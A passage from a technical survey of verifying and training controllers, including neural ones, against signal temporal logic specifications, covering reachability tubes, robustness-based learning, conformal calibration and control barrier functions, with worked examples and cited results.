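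The verifier begins with one time step for the whole horizon and halves the step until it proves the formula or finds a violating trajectory. No algorithm can decide every such problem, but Kochdumper and Bak prove that theirs finishes in finite time on all decidable instances. They argue that undecidable instances are rare because they occur only when the reachable set lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. On benchmarks from a 2022 verification competition, with 48 to 1000 states, each result took 5 to 60 seconds. The original reachset method classified all of these systems as unsafe, including the safe ones.

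The verifier also handles a mobile robot that must visit one region within 4 s, be in a second region exactly 6 s later, and avoid a third throughout. The robot's starting position is uncertain by 0.1 m in each direction, and disturbances act on its acceleration. The reachable set is never entirely inside the first region, so the original method fails at any step size, but the new one proves the formula in 2.89 s. These results are for linear systems with linear predicates, and a neural controller generally makes the closed loop nonlinear even when the physical system is linear.

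POSTECH's *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic* extends STL checking to hybrid systems with a tool that reduces the problem to a logical formula for an automated solver. Kochdumper and Bak found that this approach took 1462 s on a small example that theirs solved in 0.25 s, and they attribute the difficulty to how such solvers split up the state space.

In *Using Four-Valued Signal Temporal Logic for Incremental Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2024), Lercher and Althoff compute less of the tube by evaluating the formula while the reachability analysis is still running. Besides true and false, their logic has two values for "not yet known". One means that the tube does not extend far enough in time, so the analysis should continue. The other means that the current sets contain both satisfying and violating states, so a longer tube may not help and the sets may need refinement.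 If the requirement is to reach a charger within 100 s and the whole set is inside the charger after 2 s, the analysis can stop at 2 s.

Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic*, use this four-valued check on nonlinear systems with 6 to 12 states. They tune the system's parameters on sampled trajectories, then test the result on reachable sets. One system is a quadrotor that must never rise above 1.4 m, must stay above 0.9 m after the first second, and must keep its vertical speed below 0.1 m/s from the third second to the fifth. They use a small neural network during tuning, but it is not part of the system they verify.

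### From polynomial approximations to parallel tubes

Tools for neural controllers developed separately, and most of the effort went into the second of the four steps, bounding the network. ReachNN, from 2019, replaces the network with a Bernstein polynomial computed from the network's outputs on a regular grid of inputs. For a network with one input between 0 and 1 and Lipschitz constant L, a polynomial of degree d has an error of at most L/(2√d). Adding this error bound to the polynomial makes the enclosure sound. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the network's output can change between grid points, just as a speed limit restricts how far a trajectory can move between samples.

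The method needs only the network's outputs and a Lipschitz constant, so it works for many kinds of network. But halving the error bound takes four times the degree, and the grid has (d + 1)ⁿ points for n inputs, so a polynomial of degree 9 in six inputs requires a million evaluations. Verisig 2.0 (2021) instead carries Taylor models through the layers of networks with smooth activation functions, and NNV 2.0 (2023) passes geometric sets through them. According to Shen and Chou, linear Taylor models accumulate error at every layer, while higher-order ones are tighter but take too much computation for large networks. CROWN works backwards from the output, so its bound on each layer takes the later layers into account.

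DiffReach runs these computations in parallel on a graphics card. Two of the larger tests compare its sets with the spread of 100,000 simulated trajectories:

| System | States | Time covered | Width compared with the simulations | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six coupled quadrotors | 72 | 2 s | 1.37 times, averaged over positions | 0.20 s |
| Ten-joint arm | 40 | 1 s | 1.75 and 1.96 times, for the two coordinates of the arm's tip | 0.05 s |
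| The same arm, start set in 512 pieces | 40 | 1 s | 1.53 and 1.44 times | 0.39 s |

Simulations can miss extreme trajectories, so the computed sets are somewhat tighter than these ratios suggest. Shen and Chou timed the discrete-time mode on a neural dynamics model with three hidden layers of 96 units and random, untrained weights. DiffReach was about 100 times faster than applying CROWN jointly across all ten time steps, but its sets were slightly looser.

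Longer horizons are a bigger problem than larger numbers of states. For a neural controller flying a single quadrotor, the median volume of the computed set was 1.9 times that of the simulated one at the shortest horizon, and 18.6 times when the horizon was five times as long. If the volume is over all 12 states of the quadrotor, the larger ratio is an excess of only about 28% in each dimension. But the medians leave out the 42% of runs in which the set became infinite. An infinite set still contains every trajectory, but it can't be used to prove anything about them. Splitting the set into eight pieces along the three angles reduced the share of infinite sets to 24% and the ratio at the longest horizon to 6.2. Formulas with long deadlines are affected most, because the tube may have to extend as far as the last deadline.

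Training can make a controller easier to verify. Shen and Chou add a penalty on the width of the tube to the usual training loss, which is possible because every step of the computation is differentiable. The resulting networks tracked their references almost as well as networks trained without the penalty and had much smaller tubes.

All these tubes depend on the dynamics model. Shen and Chou state that when the model is a neural network trained on data, the guarantee covers only the trajectories of that network. They suggest adding a measured bound on the model's error to the sets. In their test, a real robot arm pushed a T-shaped block while replanning about ten times a second. This showed that the method is fast enough to use but did not test the guarantee. They also list contact as an unsolved difficulty, because the dynamics change abruptly when a robot touches an object.

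### Continuous updates and camera images

A controller usually performs better when it updates more often, but it also becomes harder to verify. Verifying ten seconds of motion requires ten analyses of the network at one update per second and a thousand at 100 per second, and each analysis adds some error. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) studies the limiting case, in which the network's output changes continuously with the state. The four steps do not apply there because no control interval has a constant input.

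ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues divide the state space into cells. In each cell, they fit a linear function to the network's outputs and add enough uncertainty to cover the fitting error. The controller becomes a linear feedback law with a bounded disturbance, which standard reachability tools can handle. The fit has to be valid everywhere the system goes during a time step, but computing that region requires the fit. They therefore estimate the region from simulations, enlarge it, compute the reachable set, and check that the set stays inside the region. If it does not, they enlarge the region and try again. Soundness also requires a proof that the added uncertainty covers the network's output everywhere in the region, and they report that some of these queries are difficult for existing network verifiers.

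The method uses the resulting sets to build a graph of which cells can lead to which others, and searching this graph gives conclusions about the system's behavior over unlimited time. The graph's edges record only the cells that the system can occupy at the end of each time step. The safety check would also have to cover the intermediate sets, which the method already computes, to rule out a brief departure from the safe region during a step.

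In their case study, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues consider an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s, steered by a network that reads images from a camera on the wing. The aircraft's two states are its distance from the centre line and its heading error. Nobody has a mathematical description of every image the camera could produce, so they follow earlier work and replace the camera with a generative network. This network produces an image from the two states and two further numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent variation in the surroundings. The generator and controller then form a single network with seven layers and four inputs. The earlier work still had to shrink the images from 200 × 360 colour pixels to 8 × 16 grey ones. The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover a shadow or a wet runway if the generator can't produce one.

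### Learned reachability values

A neural network can also predict the result of a reachability analysis, and this prediction is easy to confuse with a certified tube. In *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis*, Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) compute the states from which some choice of inputs can satisfy an STL formula. These states describe what the system could do under a suitable controller, whereas the tubes above describe what it does under a given one.

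Choi and colleagues use a value function that is negative at exactly the states from which success is possible. They compute it on a grid of states and times by solving a differential equation, then train a network to reproduce it. The computation needed to solve the equation grows rapidly with the number of states. The dangerous error is labelling a state as feasible when success is impossible from it, so the training loss penalizes predictions that are too low at such states. The penalty makes these errors rarer but does not bound them, and it applies only at the grid points. To certify the prediction, one would need a bound e on its error over all states, and would then accept only states whose predicted value is below −e.

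Separate checks can also pass when the combined task is impossible. From some states, a robot can reach either A or B in time, but not both. Choi and colleagues therefore analyse every order of visits, which means 6 orders for three targets and 120 for five. They assume no disturbances.

### Full temporal logic or reach-avoid only

Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022), in *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, observe that verification of neural controllers typically covers reach-avoid properties, in which the system reaches one region while avoiding another. They combine these into longer missions, each represented by an automaton, with a separate neural controller available for each region. A step of the automaton is verified if the reachable set avoids the forbidden regions and then lies entirely inside the target at a single time. This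 allows missions such as "visit all four regions, but not the fourth before the first". However, the logic excludes the "always" operator, and the dynamics are linear and in discrete time. The method also rejects some controllers that always succeed, because it requires all trajectories to be in the target at the same time.

| Work | System | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Roehm and colleagues | Continuous and hybrid models | STL |
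| Kochdumper and Bak | Linear, up to 1000 states | STL with linear predicates |
| Lercher and Althoff | Hybrid | STL |
| POSTECH | Hybrid | STL |
| Beaudin and colleagues | Nonlinear, 6 to 12 states, no network | STL |
| Wang and colleagues | Discrete-time linear, several neural controllers | Sequences of reach-avoid tasks |
| ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues | Two states, continuously updated neural controller | Stay on the runway and head for its centre |
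| Shen and Chou | Smooth dynamics, neural controller with zero-order hold | Obstacle avoidance and limits on tube size |

The STL methods in the table do not report results for neural controllers, and the neural methods do not check full STL in continuous time. Nothing in principle keeps them apart. Reachset temporal logic needs a sequence of sets for instants and intervals, whatever produced them, and a tool such as DiffReach computes sets of this kind. The combination would be sound, and it would handle "always" well. (The same network bounds also apply to a policy that outputs the control points of a curve.)

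Checks of "eventually" and "or" would still fail whenever different trajectories satisfy the formula at different times or in different ways. Avoiding this means tracking where each starting state leads, as Kochdumper and Bak do for linear systems. They say their framework extends to nonlinear and hybrid systems, but the reachable sets are then generally not convex, and the failing starting states form regions with curved boundaries. Searching for a violation becomes a mixed-integer problem with polynomial constraints, which is considerably harder to solve.

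## Policies trained on temporal logic scores

Verifying a neural controller against a full STL formula is difficult, but computing the robustness of one trajectory takes only a series of minima and maxima. Many researchers therefore train policies to maximize robustness and measure how often the policy satisfies the formula. This success rate describes only the tested runs, but statistical methods can extend it to new runs from the same distribution, with a stated probability.

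### Robustness as a reward

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, using a reward that scores the outcome. Standard algorithms assume the reward depends only on the current state, but robustness depends on the whole trajectory. A robot that must visit both A and B, for example, needs to know which of them it has already visited.

In *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) made recent history part of the state. Q-learning then estimates how much reward will follow each action after each history. On a grid of 100 cells where a robot can stay put or move to one of four neighbours, there are up to 62,500 histories of five positions, and each further position multiplies that limit by five. Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, report that the technique works only for formulas with at most two layers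 of temporal operators. The technique also treats time as discrete, and a policy with the best possible expected robustness can still fail from some starting states.

Expected robustness can favour a policy that violates the formula more often. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that a few trajectories with very high robustness can give a policy a high average even if it violates the formula on many others. Suppose one policy has robustness 2 on half its runs and −0.5 on the rest, while another always has 0.3. The first has the higher average, 0.75, but violates the formula half the time.

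### Robustness as a training loss

A differentiable model of the system allows training without trial and error. A program simulates a trajectory, computes a smooth version of its robustness, and calculates how each network weight affects the result.

Liu, Nishioka and Belta, in *Safe Model-based Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave the policy a memory by using a recurrent network, whose internal state carries information from one step to the next. They did not assume that the dynamics were known. Instead, they learned a model from recorded runs, trained the policy on that model, ran the policy to collect more data, and repeated the cycle. During data collection, a control barrier function corrected inputs that the model predicted to be unsafe. (BarrierNet makes this kind of correction a layer of the network.)

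In Liu and colleagues' first test, a simulated seven-joint arm had to hold its gripper in a pick-up region for half a second, then in a placing region, without hitting a ball. On 100 random starts, the success rate after each of five cycles was 0%, 2%, 14%, 83% and 100%. Training took 180 runs of the system. In the second test, three real wheeled robots played two ambulances and a fire engine, and succeeded in all 20 runs. Liu and colleagues state that nothing guarantees success from every start, and that a safety correction can make the robot violate the rest of the formula.

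Meng and Fan (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control*, assume a known model. Their network outputs a sequence of 10 to 25 inputs, and they train it on 50,000 sampled starts with the loss

average over starts of max(0, γ − ρ̃)

where ρ̃ is the smoothed robustness and γ = 0.5. The smooth minimum of y₁, …, yₙ is −(1/k) ln(e^(−ky₁) + … + e^(−kyₙ)). With k = 500 and 26 states, it is less than 0.007 below the true minimum. The threshold γ stops the policy from earning credit for unnecessary robustness. In the example of the two policies, the one that fails half the time has a loss of 0.5, and the one that always succeeds has a loss of 0.2. On a driving task, raising γ from 0 to 0.5 increased validation accuracy from 78.8% to 95.7%.

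If the threshold were at least LvΔ/2, any trajectory with zero loss would also have the margin that an "always" requirement needs between samples. But Meng and Fan did not derive their threshold of 0.5 from a speed limit, and it is not a length, because several of their predicates compare squared distances.

When the policy runs, it executes only the first input of each sequence and then replans. This creates a problem with deadlines, because "stay at A from 5 to 10 s" must become "from 4 to 9 s" one second later. Meng and Fan add timers to the state to keep track. They tested the method on six tasks:

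| Task | Requirement | Accuracy compared with the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Obey stop signs and red lights, never hit the car ahead | About 3% lower |
| Maze | Reach goals and avoid obstacles | About 3% lower |
| Ship | Stay in the river and avoid obstacles | About 3% lower |
| Ship tracking | Also return to the centre line within a time limit | 20% higher |
| Navigation | Visit destinations and recharge before the battery runs out | 45% higher |
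| Robot arm | Reach goals without hitting an obstacle or a joint limit | 8% higher |

The comparison leaves out one random search method, which did slightly better than the network on the two ship tasks and navigation but much worse on the others. Accuracy here means the share of short segments, one starting at each step, that satisfy the formula, not the share of completed missions.

A backup policy takes over when the predicted trajectory violates the formula. It tries a coarse grid of inputs for the first step, lets the network complete each trajectory, and picks the one with the highest robustness. If none satisfies the formula, it looks for one that meets at least the safety requirements, extending the grid search to more steps if necessary. With L grid values per step, searching T₀ steps produces L^T₀ candidates. If the full search finds no safe trajectory, the backup policy picks the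 trajectory that stays safe longest, so it cannot guarantee safety in every case.

Meng and Fan prove a lower bound on the chance that the backup search finds a satisfying plan. They assume that such a plan exists, that every plan within δ of it also works, and that its location is uniformly random. For one input between −1 and 1, δ = 0.1 and ten grid values, the bound is 80% per step but 11% over ten steps. The backup did much better than this in a ship-tracking test with one obstacle moved off the centre line and another larger than any in training. It raised the share of safe cases from 6% with the network alone to 100%, and accuracy from 54% to 85%.

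Longer tasks are harder to train because the gradient passes through every time step and can vanish or explode. In *Scaling Learning based Policy Optimization for Temporal Logic Tasks*, Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2024) freeze the controller's output for most time steps in each training round. They compute the gradient through a random sample of steps, usually along with the step that determines the robustness. In one task, a quadrotor has 1500 steps to clear a building and land on a moving platform. Their method reached positive robustness after 84 updates, while training with the gradient through every step had not reached it after 300. They trained from only nine starting points: the eight corners and the centre of the allowed region.

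### Diffusion, timed subgoals and automata

A diffusion model generates data by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic* (Meng and Fan, 2025) uses one to generate car trajectories from the traffic scene and rule parameters such as the speed limit. Recorded driving shows only one outcome per scene, so Meng and Fan first create more examples by optimising robustness from many initial guesses. A second network corrects generated trajectories that break the rules. During the last few denoising steps, gradient descent on the negative robustness also pushes the trajectory towards compliance.

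The plain diffusion model followed the rules in 5.0% of its trajectories. The correction network raised this to 44.2%, and the gradient steps raised it to 54.4%. Direct trajectory optimisation reached 74.6% but took 36 s instead of 0.8 s. In a closed-loop test on 26 difficult scenes, where the car chose the best of 64 trajectories at every update, 76.3% of the generated trajectories followed the rules, and two of the 26 runs ended in a collision.

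TGPO returns to reinforcement learning but rewards the policy more often. For "reach A and reach B within 160 steps", it picks specific times, such as A at step 35 and B at step 120, and rewards the policy for each subgoal. It chooses these times using a learned estimate of success. Meng and colleagues tested TGPO on five simulated systems, from a point in the plane to a walking robot with 29 state variables, and report success rates on average 31.6% higher than the best alternative. The method does not handle "or" or formulas such as "always eventually". For a "stay" subgoal, the progress marker checks only the first and last steps of the interval. Other parts of the reward discourage the policy from leaving in between, but do not prevent it.

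Bozkurt and colleagues replace the stored history with an automaton that tracks unfinished obligations. For the requirement "at every moment, the robot reaches the charger within 2 s", each observation starts a new obligation with its own clock. A visit to the charger clears all current obligations, and the robot fails if any clock passes 2 s. The policy receives the list of clocks along with the state, so the reward no longer depends on history missing from the policy's input. In simulations, this gave higher satisfaction rates on long tasks than rewards based on robustness.

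They also prove that a policy with the maximum expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. But no finite number of trials can establish that the expected return is exactly 1, since a rare failure might not have occurred yet. The theorem uses pointwise semantics, so its guarantee covers only the observed instants.

All of these methods evaluate the formula at time steps or observations:

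| Policy | Time between samples | Measured satisfaction | Claim about untested starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1/6 s (arm), 1/3 s (wheeled robots) | 100 of 100 simulated runs, 20 of 20 real ones | None |
| Meng and Fan, predictive control | 0.1–0.2 s | 95.7% on the driving task | Chance that the backup finds a plan, if one exists |
| Hashemi and colleagues | 0.05–0.26 s | At least 99,991 of 100,000 simulated runs | Statistical |
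| Meng and Fan, diffusion | 0.5 s | 76.3% of trajectories in closed loop | None |
| Meng and colleagues | One simulation step | 31.6% above the best alternative | None |
| Bozkurt and colleagues | Varies | Higher than with robustness rewards | Probability 1, if the expected return is exactly 1 |

### Calibrating on held-out trajectories

A perfect test record supports a modest guarantee. If a policy's true success probability is p, it succeeds in all n independent runs with probability pⁿ. For n = 100 and p = 0.97, this is about 5%, so 100 successes in 100 runs support a claim of at least 97%, with 95% confidence. Twenty successes in 20 runs support a claim of only at least 86% at the same confidence. These figures apply to Liu and colleagues' results only if the test results did not influence when they stopped training.

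Conformal prediction gives a bound on the robustness itself, without any assumption about the shape of its distribution. The calibration has four steps:

1. Fix the policy and draw n new starts that played no part in training.
2. Run the policy from each start and compute the robustness.
3. Choose an acceptable failure probability δ, and sort the robustness values from lowest to highest.
4. Let q be the value in position (n + 1)δ from the bottom, rounded down.

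The next run's robustness is then at least q with probability at least 1 − δ, because the new value is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. This guarantee covers the closed-loop system for starts drawn at random in the same way.

Suppose the robustness values from 19 runs, in ascending order, begin −0.05, 0.12 and 0.15 m. For δ = 0.1, the position is 20 × 0.1 = 2 and q = 0.12 m, so the next run satisfies the formula by at least 0.12 m with probability at least 90%. For δ = 0.05, the position is 1 and q = −0.05 m, which does not certify the formula. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99 runs.

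The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new runs. With only 19 calibration runs, there is about an 8% chance that the true probability for the chosen q is below 80%. Hashemi and colleagues account for this by using the exact distribution of that probability, a Beta distribution. They simulate 100,000 runs for each trained controller, check that at most nine violate the formula, and conclude with 99.5% confidence that a new run satisfies it with probability at least 99.98%. The same data support a claim of 99.99% with only 54% confidence. A robot that performed the task 1000 times a day could fail once every five days on average and still meet the 99.98% bound.

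Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, apply calibration while the system is running. A predictor estimates the final robustness ρ̂ from the trajectory so far. On held-out runs, they measure how far each estimate exceeded the true value and take a high quantile c of these errors. The true robustness is then at least ρ̂ − c with probability at least 1 − δ. If c = 0.25 m, a prediction of 0.4 m is high enough to certify the run, but 0.2 m is not. A second version calibrates the errors in the predicted states and takes the lowest robustness that those errors allow. Each bound applies to a single prediction time. If a monitor relies on ten such bounds during a run, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10δ.

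### When old runs stop predicting new ones

The ranking argument holds only if the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning their joint probability is the same in any order. Independent runs from the same distribution meet this condition, but a change in the environment breaks it. In the ship test with the displaced obstacle, the network was safe in only 6% of cases, which no calibration on the original obstacles would have predicted. In another experiment, Hashemi and colleagues trained a controller without noise, and it satisfied its formula in 65.4% of trials with noise, compared with 94.4% when it was trained with noise. Likewise, runs in a simulator support a claim about a physical robot only if the simulator reproduces the robot's behaviour.

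Reusing data causes less obvious failures. An engineer who calibrates ten policies and keeps the best one has selected partly for luck, so the final policy needs to be calibrated again on new runs. Retraining a policy also invalidates its old calibration. Overlapping segments of the same run are not independent. Meng and Fan tested the ship tasks on 20 runs of 200 steps, which provide thousands of segments but only 20 independent samples. A monitor that triggers a backup changes the trajectories the system produces, so the calibration runs must include the backup.

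Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over starting states. A policy can satisfy the 99.98% bound and still fail every time it starts in one small part of the allowed region. A reachable tube would cover that part too, if the tool could compute one tight enough to be useful.

### Calibrating a bound for every instant

If the robustness values come from sampled states, the probability applies only to satisfying the formula at those states, not along the continuous trajectory. In the running example, if all 100,000 calibration runs follow the path through the obstacle, they all pass the sampled check, and the calculation gives at least 99.98% satisfaction. Collecting more runs would not correct this, because they would also be checked only at the sampled states.

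The gap could matter in one of Hashemi and colleagues' case studies. Ten simulated cars must stay more than 0.5 m apart, and the check runs every 0.26 s. The equations of motion allow each car to travel at almost 2 m/s. Two cars that meet head-on can therefore start a step 0.51 m apart, pass through each other, and end the step 0.51 m apart on the other side without failing the check. The statistical result does not rule this out, though the trained controller may never do it.

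The solution is to calibrate a lower bound on the continuous-time robustness. For an "always" requirement, this can be the lowest sampled value minus the margin LvΔ/2. If the calibrated bound q is positive, the next run satisfies the formula at every instant with probability at least 1 − δ. In the running example, every run would score below zero, so the calibration would not certify the policy.

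In simulation, this requires little extra clearance, because the simulator can record the state much more often than the controller updates. For the ten cars, recording the state every millisecond while still updating the controller every 0.26 s would reduce the separation margin to 2 mm. Their task also requires each car to reach its goal and stay there. To cover the whole formula, the calibration can use the full-step margin and adjusted time intervals of Fainekos and Pappas, plus an allowance for any simulation error.

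## Keeping the state inside a moving safe set

A policy trained on robustness can still choose an input that leads to a violation. One remedy is to check each input before it reaches the motors and correct it if necessary. The correction can use a control barrier function b(x, t), which depends on state and time and is non-negative in an allowed set of states. An accompanying condition on the input keeps the state in that set. The guarantee covers the closed-loop system at every instant, provided that the model is correct, the state is known exactly, and an input that meets the condition is always available.

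A fixed safe set is enough to express "always avoid the obstacle". *Control Barrier Functions for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2018) uses sets that change with time, which can also express deadlines.

### A set that shrinks onto the goal

Suppose a robot stands 8 m from a charger at the end of a corridor and must come within 0.5 m of it within 10 s. Let x be its distance from the charger and u its speed towards it, with a limit of 2 m/s in either direction, so ẋ = −u. The predicate g(x) = 0.5 − x ≥ 0 is false at the start. Adding a term that starts large and falls to zero by the deadline gives

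b(x, t) = 0.5 − x + (8 − 0.8t)

The allowed set b ≥ 0 contains every x up to 8.5 − 0.8t. The robot starts inside this set, whose edge moves towards the charger at 0.8 m/s. At 10 s the set contains only positions within 0.5 m of the charger, so a robot that stays in the set until then meets the deadline.

To keep it there, the controller chooses inputs that satisfy

∂b/∂x · f(x, u) + ∂b/∂t ≥ −αb

The left side is the rate at which b changes along the motion, and α is a positive constant. The general theory replaces αb with any strictly increasing function of b that is zero at b = 0. If the inequality holds at every instant, b·e^(αt) never decreases, so b(t) ≥ b(0)e^(−αt). If b starts positive, it therefore stays positive, and the state never leaves the set.

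With α = 1 per second, the corridor robot must satisfy u ≥ 0.8 − b. At the start b = 0.5, so it must approach at 0.3 m/s or more. At the edge of the set, it must move at least as fast as the edge, which moves at 0.8 m/s. A robot that starts only 5 m away has b = 3.5 and may even reverse at full speed at first.

At each moment, the controller searches the inputs that satisfy the inequality for the one closest to a desired input. If the input enters the dynamics linearly, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. The desired input can come from any source, including a neural policy, because the proof depends only on the corrected input.

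Finding a suitable b is difficult because, at every time and every state in the set, some permitted input must satisfy the inequality. If the deadline were 3 s, for example, the edge of the set would have to move at 2.5 m/s on average, which is faster than the robot can drive.

In *Safety-Critical Control Under Timed Reach–Avoid Specifications*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derive the set from a backup controller instead of choosing a shrinking term by hand. At time t, the set contains the states from which the backup controller would safely reach the goal in the time left. If the backup drives at 2 m/s, a robot 8 m from the charger can wait 6.25 s before leaving, whereas the linear set excludes a robot that stands still for more than 0.625 s.

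### Which formulas have such a set

Yu, Tan and Dimarogonas (2023), in *Continuous-time control synthesis under nested signal temporal logic specifications*, summarise the early constructions as follows, with g as the predicate function and c to d as the time window:

| Formula | Requirement on b |
|---|---|
| Always μ, from c to d | b(x, t) ≤ g(x) throughout the window |
| Eventually μ, from c to d | b(x, t) ≤ g(x) at some time in the window |
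| μ₁ until μ₂, from c to d | Treat as "always μ₁ from 0 to d" and "eventually μ₂ from c to d" |

For "and", a smooth minimum combines the separate functions. It never exceeds the true minimum, so if it is non-negative, every separate function is too. The rule for "until" is sound but too strict. If a drone must stay below 5 m/s until it reaches a charging station within 10 s, the rule requires it to obey the speed limit for the full 10 s, even if it arrives after 3 s.

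Specifications that contain "or" need more care. Suppose the robot must reach a charger at either end of the corridor and stands midway between them. A smooth, symmetric b has zero slope there, so no input can raise it, while the shrinking term lowers it. Taking the larger of two barrier functions, one for each charger, gives a kink at the midpoint, and moving either way raises the value. *Handling Disjunctions in Signal Temporal Logic Based Control Through Nonsmooth Barrier Functions* (2022) uses functions of this kind.

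*Barrier Function-based Collaborative Control of Multiple Robots under Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2021) derives a decentralised version of the condition for teams of robots with coupled dynamics. The resulting control laws are discontinuous, so they need a different proof from the standard one, which assumes that the input varies smoothly enough with the state.

The rules in the table don't cover nested operators, such as "within 10 s, reach the charger and then stay for 5 s". Yu and colleagues handle these with a tree of sets, built from the inside of the formula outwards. In the corridor, the inner set is the last 0.5 m, from which the robot can stay at the charger for 5 s. The outer set contains the states from which it can reach the inner set within 10 s, up to 20.5 m away.

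Each temporal operator then gets its own barrier function. The first brings the robot to the charger by 10 s, and the second keeps it there for 5 s. The second must be able to cover 10–15 s, but if the robot arrives at 6 s, the controller moves that window to 6–11 s. The controller doesn't need to recompute the function because this only shifts it in time.

The method is sound, but it can be much stricter than the formula. Yu and colleagues rewrite "always (A or B)" as "always A, or always B". If four half-planes describe the outside of a box, a robot going around the box would have to stay in one half-plane throughout. They acknowledge this, but claim that the tree and the formula are equivalent for formulas without "until", and without "or" inside "always".

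Their definition doesn't support this for "always eventually". For example, suppose the formula is "at every moment in the next 10 s, the robot reaches the charger within 2 s". Regular visits satisfy the formula, but the tree uses one delay for the whole window, so the robot must arrive within 2 s and then stay for 10 s. If a second charger has the same requirement, the robot would have to be at both chargers at once to satisfy the tree.

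The guarantee also requires the quadratic program to have a solution throughout the run. Yu and colleagues note that barrier functions that are each valid alone can still conflict when active together. For nonlinear systems, computing the sets in the tree can be the hardest step.

Another approach uses spatiotemporal tubes. Zhang and colleagues describe it as turning the formula into geometric constraints and then building smooth barrier functions from them. *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025) takes this approach and, as its title indicates, aims to cover all of STL.

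### When the input stays constant between updates

The proof requires the inequality to hold at every instant, but a digital controller enforces it only when it updates the input. In the corridor, if the controller meets the inequality with equality and then keeps the input constant for τ seconds, b changes by a factor of 1 − ατ. The robot stays in the set if τ ≤ 1/α but can leave it if τ is larger.

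The failure is worse for a robot controlled through its acceleration, because acceleration doesn't directly affect the rate of change of b. The condition therefore has two stages. The first defines ψ = ḃ + p₁b, and the second requires ψ̇ + p₂ψ ≥ 0, where p₁ and p₂ are positive multipliers. This keeps ψ non-negative, which in turn keeps b non-negative, if both start non-negative. Functions with several such stages are called high-order control barrier functions.

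Let b be the distance to a wall. The robot is 0.1 m away and approaching at 1 m/s, with p₁ = 20 and p₂ = 16 per second. Then ψ = 1, and the condition requires braking at 4 m/s² or more. If the controller holds exactly 4 m/s² for half a second, the distance after t seconds is 0.1 − t + 2t². The robot is 2.5 cm past the wall's surface at 0.25 s and back to 0.1 m from the wall at the next update. With continuous updates, the required braking would have risen to about 6.8 m/s², which would have prevented the collision.

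*Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Planning with Control Barrier Functions* (Yang, Belta and Tron, 2020) closes this gap for linear systems with linear predicates by requiring the barrier condition to hold throughout each hold interval. In the wall example, an input of 4 m/s² meets the condition with equality at the update but violates it immediately afterwards, so this method would reject that input.

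When the system is linear and the input is held constant between updates, the condition requires a fixed number σ plus a sum of terms of the form c·tʲ·e^(λt) to stay non-negative. Each coefficient c depends linearly on the state or input at the last update. Once the sign of c is known, a formula gives the term's lowest value before the next update. The planner represents the signs with binary variables, divides σ among the terms, and requires each term plus its share of σ to stay non-negative. This replaces infinitely many constraints, one per instant, with a finite number in a mixed-integer quadratic program.

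The test is sufficient but not necessary, because the program uses constant shares of σ. For example, the condition 0.5 + t − t ≥ 0 always holds over one second, but the term −t alone requires a constant share of 1, which is more than the 0.5 available. Yang and colleagues claim that dividing σ does not make the test more conservative, but their proof allows the shares to change during the hold.

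The planner applies these bounds to "always" requirements and checks "eventually" only at the planning instants. In one example, a point in the plane has one second and ten control updates to travel from the lower right to the upper left and then to the upper right, without entering the lower-left quadrant. The sampled planner found a path that was valid at every update but crossed the forbidden quadrant between updates. Adding the barrier constraints removed the violation and raised the solving time from 0.063 to 0.12 s.

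Time windows don't have to line up with controller updates either. For example, a requirement might apply from 0.63 to 0.80 s when the controller updates every 0.2 s. The planner adds a time point at 0.63 s, keeps the input chosen at 0.6 s, and bounds the barrier condition over the 0.17 s until the next update.

The planner computes the whole input sequence in advance for one starting state and doesn't correct for disturbances. Its guarantee covers the linear model's motion under that sequence.

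### Learning the barrier parameters

BarrierNet adds barrier functions to a neural policy by making the quadratic program the network's last layer. The earlier layers compute a proposed input and some of the barrier parameters, and the last layer corrects that input. Because the solution is differentiable, training can adjust the earlier layers to account for the correction. The original BarrierNet learned by imitating safe example inputs, which are hard to obtain for a complicated STL task.

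In *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) train controllers on simulated trajectories, using the known dynamics and a smooth robustness score. Their formulas can join "always" and "eventually" requirements with "and", but cannot use "until", "or" between predicates, or nested temporal operators. Each region to reach or avoid after the start must be smooth and strictly convex, such as a circle or an ellipse.

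The controller has three networks. InitNet runs once at the start and determines how each allowed set changes with time. For "eventually", the added term falls linearly, as in the corridor. For an "always" window that opens later, it falls exponentially and levels off just below zero, so the set hardly shrinks during the window. InitNet also determines the initial multipliers, which depend on the starting state. For example, if the corridor robot controlled its acceleration and started at rest 8 m away, ψ would be −0.8 + 0.5p₁, so p₁ would have to be at least 1.6.

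At each update, RefNet proposes an input, and the BarrierNet module sets the multipliers for the current state and then solves the quadratic program. The controller drops an "eventually" constraint once the robot has reached the region within the constraint's time window, and drops an "always" constraint when its window closes.

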